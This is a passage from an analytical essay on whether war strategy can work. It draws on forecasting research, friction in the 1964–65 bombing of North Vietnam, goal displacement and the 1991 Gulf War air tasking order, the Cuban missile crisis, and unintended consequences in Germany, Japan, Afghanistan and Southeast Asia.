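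Overconfidence of that size compounds when a plan has several steps. A planner who gives each of four independent steps a 90 percent chance of success will calculate a 66 percent chance that the whole plan works. If the true figure for each step is 70 percent, the plan's real chance is 24 percent.

Planners may make this worse by imagining the future in detail, as they do when they write a war plan. Tetlock asked some of his experts whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities for the possible answers added up to 100 percent, as they should. When he split the question into detailed scenarios about elections, referendums and downturns, the average total rose to 158 percent. It reached 209 percent among experts who drew on many ideas rather than one big one, although they were otherwise the better forecasters. They found each scenario plausible once they had pictured it.

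Accuracy also fell the further ahead the experts predicted. Tetlock and Gardner report that the experts beat chance most easily on questions about the next year and came close to chance on questions three to five years out. Few wars achieve their political aims within a year, so this seems to be a problem for strategy. These results are averages, though, and one group of experts had modest but real foresight. A later project looked for more people like them.

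From September 2011 to June 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five teams of researchers forecast the same events every day. Most of the nearly 500 questions were about events one month to one year away. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited more than 20,000 volunteers. The team beat the official control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. About 2 percent of the volunteers did so well that Tetlock called them superforecasters. A tutorial that took an hour to read improved people's accuracy by about 10 percent.

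Foresight is therefore a skill that people can improve, at least for events up to about 18 months away. Tetlock and Gardner do not claim that superforecasters can predict events decades ahead.

### Forecasts for 25 years

Longer-range forecasts are hard to test. The funder Open Philanthropy points out in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that old predictions are often too vague to score. Comparing short-range and long-range forecasts can also mislead. The pseudonymous writer niplav analyzed two prediction websites, Metaculus and PredictionBook, and found almost no correlation between a forecast's accuracy and its range, partly because the longer-range questions drew more accurate forecasts, perhaps because they were easier.

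Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters some longer-range questions in 1988 and 1997, and could finally score their answers in 2022. Both groups estimated which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also estimated which borders would change and which regions would secede. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*.

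The researchers measured error by squaring the difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. In this table, "base rate" is the score of a forecaster who gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the event happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so this score is hard to beat.

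| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Even 25 years ahead, forecasts by specialists in nuclear proliferation had half the error of forecasts from the base rate. One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea followed in 2006. In forecasts about borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists. Both groups' error was about a third below the base rate's at five years, but only about an eighth below it at 25.

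Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because building a bomb depends on engineering that experts understand well, while border changes depend on politics that they understand much less.

The evidence is limited. Only 15 of the 47 forecasters were proliferation specialists, only three countries became declared nuclear powers, and the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly. The specialists' scores were also partly luck. In 1997 they gave nuclear war within ten years a 5 percent chance on average, while the others gave it 13 percent. The specialists scored better because no nuclear war happened, but a single one would have reversed the ranking. Still, anyone who thinks nothing can be predicted 25 years ahead has to explain the result on proliferation.

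A larger problem is that nearly all these people were predicting events they couldn't influence, whereas a strategist predicts the effects of his own actions. An officer who orders an attack on a bridge knows better than any pundit whether it is likely to be standing next week, but a strategist is also likely to overrate his own plan. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that people generally expect more short-term change than occurs, and people who propose wars usually promise large, quick changes.

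### Whether the skeptic refutes himself

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape compared past bombing campaigns to work out when bombing makes a government give way. Barry Watts, a retired Air Force officer who had written about friction and nonlinearity in air warfare, used the argument from chaos to criticize the book. He thought wars were too unpredictable for that kind of theory. Pape replied that if Watts was right, nobody, including Watts, had grounds for advising a government to do anything.

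The reply works against a skeptic who denies all prediction. "Do not start this war, because you cannot know how it will end" is a recommendation, and whoever makes it must think staying out will probably go better. Even Beyerchen must expect adaptable armies to do better on average, since he wants armies to be adaptable instead of following fixed principles.

A more careful skeptic can advise against war without contradicting himself if he says he is confident about its near effects, since shells kill people, but not about its distant benefits. But staying out of a war has distant effects too. If Britain had settled with Hitler in 1940, it might have avoided the Blitz, but nobody can say what Europe would have looked like ten years later. The skeptic has given a reason to put more weight on harms that are near and certain, and a government might reasonably accept it, but he hasn't shown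 that restraint usually works out better.

Pape's reply also proves less than a strategist needs. The skeptic has to admit that some things are predictable, but a particular war plan may depend on other things.

### What a planner can predict

In the earlier example, a government bombs three bridges to make its neighbor expel raiders. Its pilots can predict the first step well, because explosives have an immediate and well-understood effect on a bridge.

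The planner has to predict the next step, the shortage in the garrison, as a range rather than an exact day. Suppose the garrison eats 20 tons of food a day and has 300 tons in store. If nothing gets through, the food runs out in 15 days. If smugglers bring in between 5 and 10 tons a day, it lasts between 20 and 30 days. The planner can therefore estimate two weeks to a month, and check that his air force can keep the bridges unusable for a month.

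He has no such arithmetic for the last step, the neighbor's decision about the raiders. He can list the ways the cabinet might respond and ask what his government would do in each case, but any probabilities he assigns to those responses will mostly be guesses.

The predictability of a result depends less on how far off it is than on the process that produces it. Planners could have calculated the tides at Inchon years in advance, and the proliferation specialists predicted fairly well over a quarter of a century because a bomb program has requirements that outsiders can look for. A cabinet's reaction can be hard to predict even a day ahead, which is another reason to rely on control instead of coercion where the aim allows it.

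Ranges can also be wrong, as when the US Army estimated in 1941 that the Soviet army would last one to three months. Given how overconfident Tetlock's experts were, a planner should probably use wider ranges than feel natural. A plan that works across a wide range requires less foresight but usually costs more. In the bridge example, the government would have to pay for a month of bombing when two weeks might have been enough.

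## Do organizations carry out what strategists decide?

Strategists rarely carry out their own plans. A president or general gives an order, and thousands of people who never heard it firsthand turn it into flights, patrols and messages. Three of Betts's critiques, on culture, friction and goal displacement, deal with what can go wrong in that process.

### Friction

Clausewitz explained friction with the example of a traveler who decides, late in the day, to cover two more stages of his journey. With fresh horses and a good road, it should take four or five hours. At the next post he finds no horses, or bad ones, then the road gets hilly and rough, night falls, and he is glad to find any bed at all. An army has ordinary troubles like these many thousands of times, and any one soldier's delay can hold up the rest. Clausewitz concluded that in war "the simplest thing is difficult", and Betts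 thinks this is just as true of strategy.

Friction does more harm to a plan that needs every action to succeed than to one that can make up for failures later. Suppose each action has an 80 percent chance of going as planned. An air force that sends 100 aircraft against 100 tanks destroys about 80 and can go back for the other 20 the next day. But suppose a government sends a message through five actions, and the enemy will understand it only if all five happen in the right order and at the right time. The chances multiply, as in any means-ends chain, so the message has about a 33 percent chance of getting through. The government can't make up for a missing action the next day, because the enemy has already drawn a conclusion from the others.

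The air campaign against Iraq in 1991 ran into the worst weather in 14 years. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that on some days as many as half the sorties (single flights by one aircraft) did not attack or missed their assigned targets. The coalition lost time, but it flew again and still wrecked the Iraqi army. Bad weather did more lasting damage in Vietnam, where the Johnson administration was using aircraft to send messages.

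### The bombing of North Vietnam, 1964–65

In 1964 the Johnson administration wanted North Vietnam to stop supporting the insurgency in the South. In *When Governments Collide*, Thies reconstructs how officials tried to achieve this by combining "restrained but rising pressures" with diplomatic messages. Each step was supposed to hurt a little and make Hanoi think about how much it still had to lose. For this to work, Hanoi had to see the steps as one controlled series, with each American move responding to something North Vietnam had done.

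In June a Canadian diplomat, Blair Seaborn, took a message to Hanoi that the United States did not want to overthrow North Vietnam's government but was running out of patience. Several operations then interfered with one another within a few days.

On the night of July 30, South Vietnamese boats shelled two North Vietnamese islands under a covert program that the Americans directed. In a separate operation, the American destroyer *Maddox* was arriving off the same coast to collect electronic intelligence. On August 1 and 2, aircraft from Laos bombed North Vietnamese villages near the border. On August 2, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the *Maddox*.

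Johnson did not retaliate, but he sent the *Maddox* back with a second destroyer. On the night of August 3, the South Vietnamese boats raided the coast again. The next night both destroyers reported another attack, which almost certainly never happened. Johnson responded by bombing North Vietnam's patrol-boat bases and an oil depot.

To Washington, this looked like unprovoked aggression at sea followed by a measured reprisal. Hanoi had seen attacks from the sea and the air within a few days, while an American warship was offshore, and then a bombing raid in response to an attack it had not made. It had good reason to think that the United States had already decided to widen the war and was inventing an excuse.

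On November 1, communist guerrillas shelled the Bien Hoa air base near Saigon, killing several Americans and wrecking a number of bombers. The American presidential election was two days away, and Johnson did not retaliate. He also did not retaliate after a bomb killed two more Americans on Christmas Eve at the Brinks Hotel, which housed American officers in Saigon. Anyone in Hanoi trying to work out what would trigger American reprisals would have been baffled, because the United States had bombed in response to an imaginary attack but not after these two deadly ones.

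On February 7, 1965, guerrillas killed eight Americans at Pleiku, and this time Johnson ordered air strikes on several barracks in the North. Monsoon clouds covered most of the targets, and American aircraft hit only one on the first day. Officials had wanted to show resolve, but the raid looked feeble. It also insulted the Soviet government, which Washington hoped would restrain the North, because the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was visiting Hanoi at the time. A sustained bombing campaign, Rolling Thunder, was due to begin on February 20. A coup attempt in Saigon and more bad weather delayed it until March 2, and its second raid came almost two weeks later.

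Hanoi could have concluded that the Americans were determined to go to war whatever it did, so concessions would gain it nothing, or that they were unwilling to fight, so it did not need to concede. Either conclusion gave it reason to carry on, and by the end of 1964 it was already sending regular army units south.

Betts concedes that he has no good answer to the friction critique when a strategy depends on subtle signals. But friction may not fully explain why the bombing of North Vietnam failed. North Vietnam's leaders cared far more about unifying the country than about barracks and oil tanks, so they might not have given in even if the raids had been perfectly timed.

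### Misreading, with and without a difference in culture

The skeptic also argues that signals depend on shared assumptions, which enemies from different cultures lack. American officials expected that if they gradually increased the bombing, Hanoi would eventually decide that its losses outweighed what it could gain by fighting. North Vietnam's leaders had spent decades fighting for a revolution and may not have weighed losses against gains at all.

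But governments with much in common also misread each other. In *Alliance Politics* (1970), the political scientist Richard Neustadt studied two quarrels between Britain and the United States, over the Suez Canal in 1956 and over the canceled Skybolt missile in 1962. The officials shared a language, and many had worked together in the Second World War. They still misjudged what their counterparts wanted, largely because they did not follow the politics inside the other government. Cultural differences probably make misreading worse, but a message that leaves a lot to interpretation can fail even between close allies.

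Betts answers the cultural critique by arguing that blunt messages do get through. In January 1991 President Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein, warning of terrible consequences if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Iraq set fire to the oil wells but did not use chemical weapons, and historians disagree about why it held back. Still, the Iraqis seem to have understood the letter and disregarded part of it, because it's hard to believe that they understood the warning about chemical weapons but misread the one about oil.

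Blunt statements also have a drawback. A government that says exactly what it will do must then do it or appear to have been bluffing, which is one reason officials are drawn to hints.

### Goal displacement

Organizations rely on standard operating procedures, fixed routines for recurring situations. Without them, thousands of people could not work together quickly. According to Carpenter's summary of the political scientist Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), in *Joint Operations in the Gulf War* (1995), people in large organizations fall back on routine to avoid uncertainty and seldom change it until something has gone badly wrong.

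In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described a further step, now called goal displacement. People who follow a rule for years come to value it for its own sake and forget its purpose. An army in this condition obeys its orders but carries them out using familiar methods, whether or not they suit the war.

Andrew Krepinevich, then an Army officer, argued in *The Army and Vietnam* (1986) that the US Army fought in South Vietnam the way it had trained and equipped itself to fight the Soviet army in Europe. It sent large units with heavy firepower to hunt the enemy's main forces, although protecting villagers from guerrillas called for small units that stayed in one place. The Marines tried this on a small scale by having squads live in villages alongside local militia, but General William Westmoreland, the American commander, never adopted the approach widely.

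Westmoreland hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than they could be replaced, and his headquarters measured progress by counting bodies. Pentagon analysts found that the communists started most of the fights, so the communists could keep their losses bearable by fighting less. American officers whose careers depended on the count had a strong incentive to inflate it.

Colonel Harry Summers had come close to the opposite conclusion in *On Strategy* (1982). He thought the Army had worried too much about guerrillas and should have used conventional forces to block the routes from the North, leaving the villages to the South Vietnamese. He could point out that the war ended in 1975 when a regular army with tanks took Saigon. A defender of Krepinevich can answer that the Americans had gone home by then because the public would no longer support such a costly war.

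This disagreement makes goal displacement hard to diagnose, because nobody can say that routine displaced the right strategy without knowing what that strategy was. If Summers was right, the Army's habits were closer to what the war needed than the Army's critics think. Washington also left Westmoreland largely free to fight inside South Vietnam as he saw fit, so those habits may have filled a gap that the strategists had left.

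### The air tasking order of 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition's air forces worked from a daily air tasking order, which could run to 300 pages and listed each flight's target, call sign and airspace. Lieutenant General Charles Horner of the US Air Force was in charge of the order.

An Army corps commander who wanted a target bombed sent a request to the Army's headquarters in the theater, which combined it with others. From February, Lieutenant General Calvin Waller, the deputy commander of the whole force, reviewed the combined list. Waller's superior, General Norman Schwarzkopf, could then change the list at his evening meeting. Colonel Richard Lewis, one of the air planners, wrote in Airpower Journal (1994) that the attack was still 34 hours away at that point.

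Two weeks into the air war, planners had included 17 percent of the Army's nominated targets in the order, and aircraft had struck 12 percent. Many Army officers thought the Air Force was fighting its own war against distant targets in Iraq. Waller told Carpenter he suspected the air planners of trying to win without a ground attack so they could say air power had won the war alone.

Lewis defended the planners with a list of 42 targets that the Army's VII Corps had submitted on January 31.

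| Targets on the VII Corps list | Number | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Out of date, or already hit and awaiting a damage report | 14 | Rejected |
| Anti-aircraft sites, mostly last confirmed a week or more earlier | 13 | Rejected |
| Infantry battalions spread out in trenches | 9 | Rejected as unsuitable for air attack |
| Others | 6 | Included in the order |

The Army had last confirmed one of the anti-aircraft sites in November. Lewis was defending his own side, but Lieutenant General John Yeosock, who commanded the Army forces in the theater, told Carpenter that he had also rejected some of the corps' requests because the targets were not valid.

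Schwarzkopf himself caused some of the rejections. He did not want the most effective aircraft used on Iraqi units that were already below half strength. He also postponed the main attack on front-line artillery until a few days before the ground war, because Iraq could replace any guns it lost early. The corps commanders did not learn of the half-strength rule until after the war, according to Airpower Journal. The Air Force was carrying out Schwarzkopf's strategy, but it appeared to them to be ignoring the Army.

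The Army's routine for assessing bomb damage also caused trouble. Schwarzkopf planned to send in ground troops only after air attacks had cut Iraqi strength by half. At first, Army headquarters counted a kill only if an A-10 pilot reported it or satellites or other intelligence confirmed it. At the end of January, after two weeks of bombing, it rated the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, at 99 percent strength. It rated the Iraqi army in the theater as a whole at 93 percent, a loss of about half a percent a day. At that rate, the ground attack could not have begun until about day 100 of the air war, while the original plan had allowed for 26 days. Schwarzkopf attacked on day 38, when the official estimate of Iraqi strength was still 63 percent.

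### The Marines and the order

The Marine Corps has its own aircraft and trains their crews mainly to support Marines on the ground. Before the war, it agreed to give Horner all its A-6 bombers and half its F/A-18 fighters until preparations for the ground attack began. Some Marine planners in Riyadh came to think their part of the front was not getting its fair share of air strikes, and they found ways around the order.

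One was to keep their plans from the officers who chose targets, then submit the plans late at night as "changes" to the clerks who typed up the order. Another was to list targets that headquarters had not approved as alternates, which nobody checked closely. A Marine officer would then telephone the air wing and ask it to hit the alternate, and some pilots skipped the main target altogether.

Lieutenant General Royal Moore, the Marines' air commander, entered far more flights in the air tasking order (ATO) than he needed, so that he had aircraft available every few minutes, and canceled the ones he did not want. "I kind of gamed the ATO process," he told *Proceedings* in *Marine Air* (1991), an interview reprinted in the anthology *U.S. Marines in the Persian Gulf, 1990-1991*. He said the Navy began by listing only the flights it meant to make, but within days was doing the same as he was.

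This can be read as sabotage. Carpenter calls the Marines' manipulation of targets a classic case of bureaucratic politics, in which loyalty to one's own service comes before the larger plan. The manipulation may also have hurt the Marines. Most of their aircraft could not use precision weapons against dug-in tanks, and their insistence on using their own aircraft delayed their getting better ones. About a week before the ground attack, they had to ask for help. When the attack began, official estimates put the Iraqi front line at 33 percent strength opposite the Army and 59 percent opposite the Marines. The real gap may be smaller, because the two headquarters counted kills by different rules.

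Moore saw his method as a correction to central control, which he thought worked well for planning a war three or four days ahead but responded badly to a fast-moving battle. His surplus flights gave him aircraft to send wherever they were needed. When one of Horner's planners, Lieutenant Colonel David Deptula, complained that the Marines were subverting the process, Horner asked whether the Air Force could do what Deptula wanted with its own aircraft. Deptula said it could, and Horner told him to leave the Marines alone, because a quarrel over doctrine in the middle of a war would do more harm.

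Moore's surplus flights seem easier to defend than the disguised targets. The flights made the order less accurate, but they mostly gave him spare capacity, whereas the officers who telephoned air wings were reversing their commander's decisions and hiding it from him. The coalition had enough aircraft to absorb both practices, so the episode is poor evidence of what would happen in a more evenly matched war.

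Air Force planners also departed from the order. Deptula and his superior, Brigadier General Buster Glosson, sometimes listed a flight for one purpose and, without telling Schwarzkopf, sent it to a target that an Army corps wanted. Carpenter, an Air Force major, considers this better than ordinary rational behavior because it helped another service. For Schwarzkopf, though, it was much like what the Marines did, because in both cases the order he had approved did not show where his aircraft were going.

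### When routines help

Betts also replies that organizations can be smarter than the people in them, because they preserve experience that no single member has. After the disappointing strength reports in January, Glosson asked a team from the Air Force's weapons school for ideas. On February 3 they proposed using experienced pilots to find targets and direct other aircraft onto them, as the Air Force had done in Vietnam. A fighter wing asked for much the same thing that day. The first of these pilots, called "Killer Scouts," were over the Republican Guard the next morning.

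On February 5, F-111F bombers began attacking individual tanks at night with laser-guided bombs, another method tried late in the Vietnam War. By the end of the month they were destroying up to 150 armored vehicles a night. The generals had demanded better results, and officers of much lower rank remembered the methods that achieved them.

Sensible routines can still do harm at the wrong moment. During the ground war, aircraft needed a controller's direction to attack Iraqis between coalition troops and a boundary called the fire support coordination line. The rule was meant to keep pilots from bombing their own side. On February 27, VII Corps moved the line about 50 miles ahead of its troops. Lewis, an airman writing about an Army decision, believes that this allowed the escape of two divisions of the Republican Guard, the force Schwarzkopf most wanted to destroy. Horner and Glosson tried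 to have the line moved back, but the corps commander, Lieutenant General Frederick Franks, talked Schwarzkopf out of it.

### The Cuban missile crisis

Many scholars took their idea of how organizations frustrate leaders from Allison's book on the crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Allison repeated a story that President Kennedy had earlier ordered American missiles out of Turkey and was furious to find them still there. He also suggested that the Navy had kept its blockade line far from Cuba after Kennedy told it to move closer.

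Later research overturned both examples. Kennedy had asked officials to study how to remove the missiles from Turkey but had not ordered it done. Historians who checked the naval records found no sign that the Navy had disobeyed him about the blockade line. In a 1992 article in *International Security*, the political scientist David Welch reexamined Allison's evidence and found that leaders had overridden routines more often than Allison's theory implied.

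Researchers have also found failures of control that Allison did not know about. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan describes how the Air Force went ahead with a scheduled missile test from California at the height of the crisis, apparently without anyone considering how it might look to Moscow. On October 27 an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another U-2 without Moscow's permission.

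Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier that if this happened, the United States would bomb the missile site responsible. Some of them now read the attack as deliberate escalation by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, but Kennedy held off. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles had to leave Cuba, that Washington needed an answer the next day, and that the American missiles would leave Turkey within months if Moscow kept this part secret. Khrushchev was already leaning toward withdrawal, and the ambassador's report sped up his decision. He announced the next day that he would remove the missiles.

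## What happens when opponents and the wider system react?

Kennedy and Khrushchev ended their crisis within two weeks, but most wars last long enough for each side to study what the other is doing and adapt. In Betts's eighth critique, the skeptic argues that this mutual adaptation gradually takes control away from the strategist. The enemy fights back, the army changes its plan, and the new plan requires bases, allies or targets that nobody wanted at the start. Eventually the government chooses its aims to suit the war it is already fighting.

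### An enemy who adapts

The political scientist Robert Jervis, author of *System Effects* (1997), gives a small example from Vietnam in an essay in Czerwinski's anthology *Coping with the Bounds*. When reconnaissance found few targets on some stretches of North Vietnam's supply lines, the US Air Force stopped patrolling them. The North Vietnamese then started using those stretches again.

A strategist who knows which side is stronger can still fail to predict what the enemy will do. In 1941 American officials judged that the United States would defeat a Japanese attack, so they did not expect one. Jervis points out that they judged the strength of the two sides correctly but failed to predict what Japan would do, because Japan's leaders saw the situation less accurately. To predict an enemy's next move, a strategist has to know what the enemy believes, including any mistaken beliefs.

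### Germany, 1914–18

Before 1914 the German General Staff expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Its Schlieffen Plan was to beat France in about six weeks, while Russia was still assembling its army, and then turn east. Most of the German army would march through neutral Belgium to get around the French border forts.

In July 1914 Germany's quarrel was mainly with Russia, over Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia, but Germany had no current plan for fighting Russia alone. On August 1 Kaiser Wilhelm II wrongly believed that Britain had offered to keep France out of the war, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. Germany went ahead with the invasion of Belgium, which brought Britain into the war.

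The French and British stopped the German army on the Marne in September, and a British naval blockade began to cut off Germany's food and raw materials. Germany replied with submarines, which were most effective when they sank merchant ships without warning. But this killed neutral passengers, and American protests twice made Germany restrict the attacks. In December 1916 the head of the naval staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. He expected the United States to declare war, but thought Britain would give in before American troops could make a difference.

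Germany began the campaign in February 1917, and the United States entered the war in April. The submarines sank more British shipping than the Germans had thought necessary, but Britain held out. According to Jervis, the British knew that the Americans would rescue them, so they put up with shortages that would otherwise have broken their will. Holtzendorff's calculation depended on how much hardship Britain would bear, and carrying out his plan made Britain willing to bear more. The sinkings also pushed the British navy into escorting merchant ships in convoys, which it had long thought impractical, and losses fell.

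Germany's war aims grew as well. In September 1914, when victory over France seemed close, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg approved a list that included French iron-ore fields, a Belgium under German control and a customs union across central Europe. In March 1918 Germany made the new Soviet government give up Poland, the Baltic provinces and Ukraine. Hundreds of thousands of German soldiers stayed in the east to hold these gains while the army in France ran short of men for its last offensive.

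The skeptic thinks the war itself produced Germany's aims, because as more Germans died, their leaders felt they needed greater gains to justify the losses. But the historian Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that German leaders had wanted much of this expansion before the war. If he was right, the fighting gave them an opportunity to pursue aims they already had, and Germany is weaker evidence for the skeptic than it seems. Historians still disagree about how far the September 1914 list reflected earlier plans.

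### Japan in 1942

Success can also lead a government to depart from its plan. When Japan attacked in December 1941, it planned to seize the oil and rubber of Southeast Asia, set up a ring of island bases around its conquests, and defend them until the Americans tired of fighting. It took nearly everything it wanted in about five months, with much lighter losses than its planners had feared.

The high command then approved attacks on Port Moresby in New Guinea, on Midway in the central Pacific, and on the Aleutian Islands off Alaska. In May the attempt on Port Moresby led to a battle in the Coral Sea, in which one of Japan's six large aircraft carriers was damaged and another lost many of its aircraft. Neither carrier could go to Midway in June, where American aircraft sank the other four. Some Japanese officers later blamed the defeat on "victory disease."

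Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who commanded the fleet, did have a reason to attack. He knew that American shipyards would soon outbuild Japan's, and he wanted to destroy the American carriers while he still had the advantage. If he was right, the original plan to dig in and wait would also have led to defeat. But his reasoning supported attacking Midway with every carrier Japan had, and Japan instead attacked in three directions within about a month.

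### When changing the aim makes sense

Betts replies that it is often rational to let the means affect the ends. Fighting teaches a government what its army can do and how hard the enemy will resist, and it would be foolish to ignore this. Clausewitz wrote that the political aim has to adapt to the means available. In Korea, Truman first fought to save the South, tried to unify the country after the landing at Inchon, and went back to saving the South after China intervened. The attempt at unification turned out badly, but abandoning it was sensible, and a president who refused on principle to revise his aims could not have done so.

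This defense is limited because a series of sound decisions can still produce a bad war. Suppose a government values victory at 100 and expects it to cost 60 in the same units. It spends 50 and then learns that victory will cost another 60. Leaving aside the chance of defeat, it should continue, because it can't recover the 50 and the next 60 still buys something worth 100. But the war will now cost 110 in total, so the government will wish it had never started. If the new estimate is also too low, the same reasoning will justify continuing again.

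The government in this example keeps the value of victory fixed. If it instead raised that value to 150 because so many soldiers had died, it would be using its losses to justify further losses rather than learning from the war. Outsiders would find the two cases hard to tell apart, because in both the leaders say that they have come too far to stop.

### Where unintended consequences come from

Wars are only one source of results that nobody planned. In 1936 Merton, the sociologist who later described goal displacement, listed five reasons why deliberate actions have consequences that people do not anticipate:

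- Ignorance: people do not know enough, and often cannot find out before they have to act.
- Error: people assume, for example, that what worked last time will work again. Hitler expected Britain and France to give way over Poland in 1939 as they had over Czechoslovakia at Munich, but Munich had changed their minds about him.
- The "imperious immediacy of interest": someone wants the immediate result so badly that he does not consider what will follow.
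- Basic values: people do what their values require without regard to the consequences. Merton's example was Protestants whose hard work and thrift made them rich, which then weakened their austere way of life.
- Self-defeating prediction: a forecast changes what people do once they hear it. Marx's prediction that workers would grow poorer helped to inspire the labor unions that raised their wages.

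More research would help with ignorance and some kinds of error, but it would do little for a leader who has the information and doesn't want to look at it. Merton also warned against assuming that unanticipated consequences are always unwelcome.

### Effects that travel through a system

Merton looked mainly for causes in the people who act, while Jervis looked at the connections between them. Jervis calls a set of things a system if changing some of them changes others, and if the whole behaves differently from its parts. He argues that people within a system can't confine an action to the effect they want, and quotes the biologist Garrett Hardin's line that "we can never do merely one thing."

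Some effects are indirect. In 1890 Germany let its Reinsurance Treaty with Russia lapse, partly to simplify its diplomacy. Russia turned to France, which left Germany more dependent on Austria-Hungary, a weaker and less stable ally.

Other effects come from interaction, which Beyerchen also stressed. Jervis thinks the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 affected American policy more because it came soon after the Iranian revolution had weakened the American position and frightened America's allies.

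Feedback occurs when an action changes the conditions that led to it. In Jervis's reading, for example, Japan's precautions against a war with the West brought that war about. Japan in the 1930s feared that a future war might cut it off from raw materials, so it conquered Manchuria, then fought a larger war in China, then occupied Indochina. Each move provoked resistance that made the next one seem necessary. The last provoked an American oil embargo, and Japan attacked before its oil ran out.

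Feedback can also stabilize a situation. Drivers who think a road is dangerous slow down, which makes it safer than it looks. Jervis thinks the Cuban missile crisis ended peacefully partly because both governments knew how easily it could lead to war.

A critical review of *System Effects* objects that many of Jervis's examples are familiar to economists and have nothing to do with nonlinearity. A policy can backfire even when every reaction is strictly proportional. Suppose two neighboring countries have equal armies, and one adds 10 divisions. The second country adds 1.2 divisions for each new one it sees, and the first then adds half a division for each one the second adds.

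The first country adds 10 divisions, its neighbor responds with 12, the first country adds 6 more, the neighbor adds 7.2, and so on. Each round is 0.6 times the size of the one before (1.2 × 0.5), so the first country ends up with 10 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 25 new divisions and its neighbor with 30. The first country set out to gain a lead and is now 5 divisions behind. If it had started by adding 20, it would have ended up 10 behind.

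The first country could have foreseen the outcome if it had known how strongly its neighbor would react, and it might have learned that from earlier arms races. Backfires of this kind come from ignoring a reaction that someone could have estimated, whereas better information barely extends how far ahead anyone can predict a chaotic system. Jervis thinks that looking for these dynamics gives people new ways to act effectively.

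### Afghanistan and Southeast Asia

After the Soviet invasion, the United States armed the Afghan guerrillas. The CIA paid for weapons, Saudi Arabia matched the American money, and Pakistan's intelligence service distributed the weapons, favoring Islamist groups. From 1986 they included Stinger missiles, which one man could fire at a helicopter. The last Soviet troops left in February 1989, so judged by its own aim, the program was one of the most successful of the Cold War.

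The guerrillas overthrew the Soviet-backed government in 1992 and then fought one another for Kabul. The Taliban, which emerged during this civil war, captured the city in 1996 and sheltered Osama bin Laden, who had first gone to the region to help fight the Soviets. In 2001 his organization, al-Qaeda, killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States.

Several links in the causal chain from the Stingers to September 11 are doubtful. Bin Laden and the other Arab volunteers had their own money, and there is no good evidence that the CIA funded him. Pakistan and Saudi Arabia would probably have armed the guerrillas without the Americans. Washington lost interest in Afghanistan after the Soviets left, and a different policy in the 1990s might have changed what followed. American aid may have made the attacks more likely, but nobody can say by how much.

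The United States failed in Vietnam, but much of what it had feared did not happen. American officials had argued that if South Vietnam fell to communism, its neighbors would follow. Communists took South Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia in 1975, but Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia stayed non-communist and grew much richer. The communist governments were soon fighting one another, with Vietnam invading Cambodia in 1978 and China attacking Vietnam in 1979. By 1995 Vietnam had diplomatic relations with the United States and had joined ASEAN, the regional association that its anticommunist neighbors had founded.

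Washington welcomed this result, but many people in the region had suffered terribly before it came about. The Khmer Rouge killed well over a million Cambodians, and hundreds of thousands of Vietnamese fled by sea. Singapore's prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, disputed that the good part was an accident. He argued that the American war had given the rest of Southeast Asia time to build stronger economies and governments. If he was right, the United States achieved part of its larger aim despite losing the war. The alternative is that the neighbors were never in much danger and the war was unnecessary. Either way, anyone judging the war in 1975 would have missed much of what later mattered, as would anyone judging the Afghan program in 1989.

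### Arguments that fit every plan

Stories like these can lead people to answer any proposal by saying that it will backfire, a habit the economist Albert Hirschman studied in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). Truthout's *The Smugness of Unintended Consequences* summarizes the three arguments he found opponents of reform repeating: perversity (the reform will produce the opposite of what it aims at), futility (it will change nothing), and jeopardy (it will destroy something more valuable). Hirschman thought these arguments were sometimes true, but that they need evidence each time because people make them whatever the proposal.

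The perversity and futility arguments also conflict with each other. A critic who says that bombing will make the enemy fight harder assumes that the enemy responds strongly, while a critic who says it will make no difference assumes that the enemy hardly responds at all. Someone who makes both arguments against the same plan has probably not worked out what the plan would do.

Jervis admits that books like his select cases in which things went wrong. If 20 of 100 policies backfire, a book about only those 20 can leave readers thinking that policies usually backfire. Working out how often policies backfire requires counting the other 80 too, which is difficult because the effects spread widely and arrive late. Monteiro, in *Symposium on Jervis's System Effects*, argues that many of the most important effects in politics don't suit the strict statistical methods political scientists now prefer,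 and that scholars must study them anyway.

### The hiding hand

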